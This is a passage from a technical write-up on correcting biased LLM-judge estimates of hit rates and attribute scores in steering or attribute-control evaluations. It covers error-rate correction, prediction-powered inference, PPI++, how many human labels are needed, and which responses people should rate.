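Pre-Control also reports a rate of about 8% for [4, 4, 4, 2, 2], but nobody has published ArmoRM's error rates for this target, so the illustration doesn't show that the reported hits are false. It does show that the true rate depends heavily on how often the grader accepts misses. If the grader accepts 80% of true hits, a reported rate of 8% means a true rate of 7.7% if it accepts 2% of misses, 4% if it accepts 5%, and 0% if it accepts 8%.

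Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for use in disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model judges and show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The reported rate is correct only when the true rate t equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is 33% for the illustrative grader. At a true rate of 5%, that grader would report 13.5%.

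### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate formula uses the human ratings only to learn about the grader. Those ratings also contain direct evidence about the hit rate, and prediction-powered inference uses both. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that judges are biased and correcting the bias statistically. The estimate is

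average grader score on many responses + average of (human − grader) on a few.

For a hit rate, each score is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Suppose the grader marks 31% of 1,000 responses as hits. People and the grader then both rate another 200 responses, drawn at random from the output of the same control method. People mark 28% of them as hits, and the grader marks 33%. The grader is 5 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 31% − 5% = 26%.

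This is lower than the human raters' figure of 28%. The grader found a higher rate of hits in the 200 than in the 1,000, which suggests that the smaller sample had slightly more hits than usual by chance. The method adjusts for that.

The same calculation works for average scores. If a grader gives 1,000 responses an average verbosity score of 2.6, and its scores on the rated sample average 0.4 points higher than people's, the corrected estimate is 2.2.

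A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore adds a weight λ:

human average + λ × (grader's average on the large sample − grader's average on the small one).

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings. The user chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. If the grader has scored very many responses and its scores correlate with human ratings at r, the best λ multiplies the variance from human sampling by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.81, 200 human ratings combined with the grader's scores give an estimate as precise as about 580 human ratings alone. At 0.23, the equivalent is about 211, so the grader adds almost no precision.

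The next table compares the methods for the illustrative grader when the true hit rate is 30%. The grader alone has scored 1,000 responses, and both people and the grader have scored another 200. The margins are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from standard variance formulas.

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Grader alone, ignoring its errors | ±2.9 |
| Grader corrected by its error rates | ±7.8 |
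| People alone | ±6.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±4.9 |

The first margin is the smallest only because it leaves out the grader's errors. If the true rate were 5%, the same calculation would give a narrow margin around 13.5%. The error-rate correction does worse than reporting only what people found in the 200 responses. Lee and colleagues found the same for real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the error-rate correction to be more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

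The error-rate correction remains valid even if the share of hits in the rated sample differs from the share in the tested responses, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both. This is an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a rated sample that represents the tested responses.

### How many ratings are enough?

A few hundred human ratings can bring a score correction close to its best performance. Subasic and colleagues stopped fitting after 100 or 200 ratings and compared the result with the best that each correction achieved at any point. The median result was about 9% worse after 100 ratings and 5% to 6% worse after 200. For corrections fitted in one go, using all the available ratings instead of a tenth of them reduced the error by only 4.3%. These figures are for one attribute and one judge at a time. A user with five attributes needs five corrections,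 but can collect the ratings for all of them on the same set of responses.

A hit rate needs more care, because the margin depends on how well people have measured both of the grader's error rates. For the error-rate correction, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + t²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of responses that only the grader scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of misses and hits that people identified. The interval is roughly 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction, with small adjustments for small samples and with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. Scoring more responses with the grader shrinks only the first term.

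Lee and colleagues say about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide in one example. That example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Their formula also seems to require 200 hits and 200 misses, since 100 of each give a width of about 13 points. For the illustrative grader at a true rate of 30%, a margin of ±5 points requires roughly 340 labels, even with unlimited grader scores.

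When few responses hit the target, most of the labels should go to misses. By Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb, a user with 200 labels and a reported hit rate of 8% should label about 178 misses and 22 hits. Even 200 labeled misses may be too few to tell whether any of the reported hits are real. If the grader accepts 10 of the 200, its true false-acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, so false acceptances could account for the whole 8%. If it accepts only 4, the upper end is about 5%, so at least some of the hits are real.

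People can't label a fixed number of hits without finding them first, and if 5% of responses are true hits, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a two-stage design that helps. The grader scores every response, and people rate a subsample whose size the researcher sets in advance based on the precision needed. People rate a larger share of the responses for which the grader's scores are a poor guide to human ratings. The researcher knows each response's chance of selection, so the analysis can correct for the uneven sampling.

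For example, suppose a grader accepts 80 of 1,000 responses. People rate 40 of those and find that 20 are true hits. They also rate 160 of the 920 rejected responses and find 8 true hits, or 5%. The estimated hit rate is

0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 5% = 8.6%,

with a margin of about 3.3 points, compared with 3.9 for 200 responses picked at random. The reported 8% was nearly right, but for the wrong reason, since half the accepted responses were misses and more than half of the true hits were among the rejected ones. This estimate can't become negative, and it doesn't borrow error rates from other data.

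Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends calculating intervals with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on random resamples of the data. The resampling should follow the study's design, so if a test compares steered and unsteered responses to the same prompts, each resample should keep the two responses to a prompt together.

### Which responses people should rate

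Estimating a grader's errors once, on HelpSteer2's existing human ratings, and reusing the estimate for every control method fails if the grader makes different errors on steered text. Fiedler found that a judge's errors differed widely between two ordinary models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted Qwen's correct answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points.

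Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate ratings | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the corrected estimate was far worse than the uncorrected one, and its interval wrongly ruled out any lead for Gemma. Separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the estimate was useless because dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies every error. Only PPI++ gave the right direction, but it overstated the lead. For a judge this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

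A grader's error could differ between steered and unsteered responses, for example if steering adds repetition that the grader misses, so comparing them requires human ratings of both. A change of task or set-up also requires new human ratings. In the voice-agent study by Singh and colleagues, human scores for avoiding unnecessary confirmations were 2.2 times GPT-4.1's in telecom but 0.66 times in retail. Applying the telecom correction to retail would have raised scores that were already too high. Within telecom, the ratio rose to 4.0 when the agent also received a description of the customer.

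The sample also has to cover the levels the user asks for. HelpSteer2 contains few incoherent responses, so it provides almost no evidence about what a coherence score of 1 from the grader means. A straight line fitted to that data will still produce an answer there, by extending a trend from the top of the scale. If a study tests verbosity targets from 0 to 4, people should rate responses to each target, because a grader may recognise a 0 easily but confuse a 2 with a 3.

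A grader's false acceptance rate also depends on how close the misses are to the target. If the target is [4, 4, 4, 2, 2], a grader will rarely accept a rambling response with a verbosity of 4, but it could easily accept one that people score [4, 4, 4, 2, 3]. If the rated sample consists mostly of obvious misses, the estimated false acceptance rate will be too low and the corrected hit rate too high. A random sample of the control method's own output, drawn separately from the responses the grader accepts and those it rejects, will represent near misses in the right proportion.
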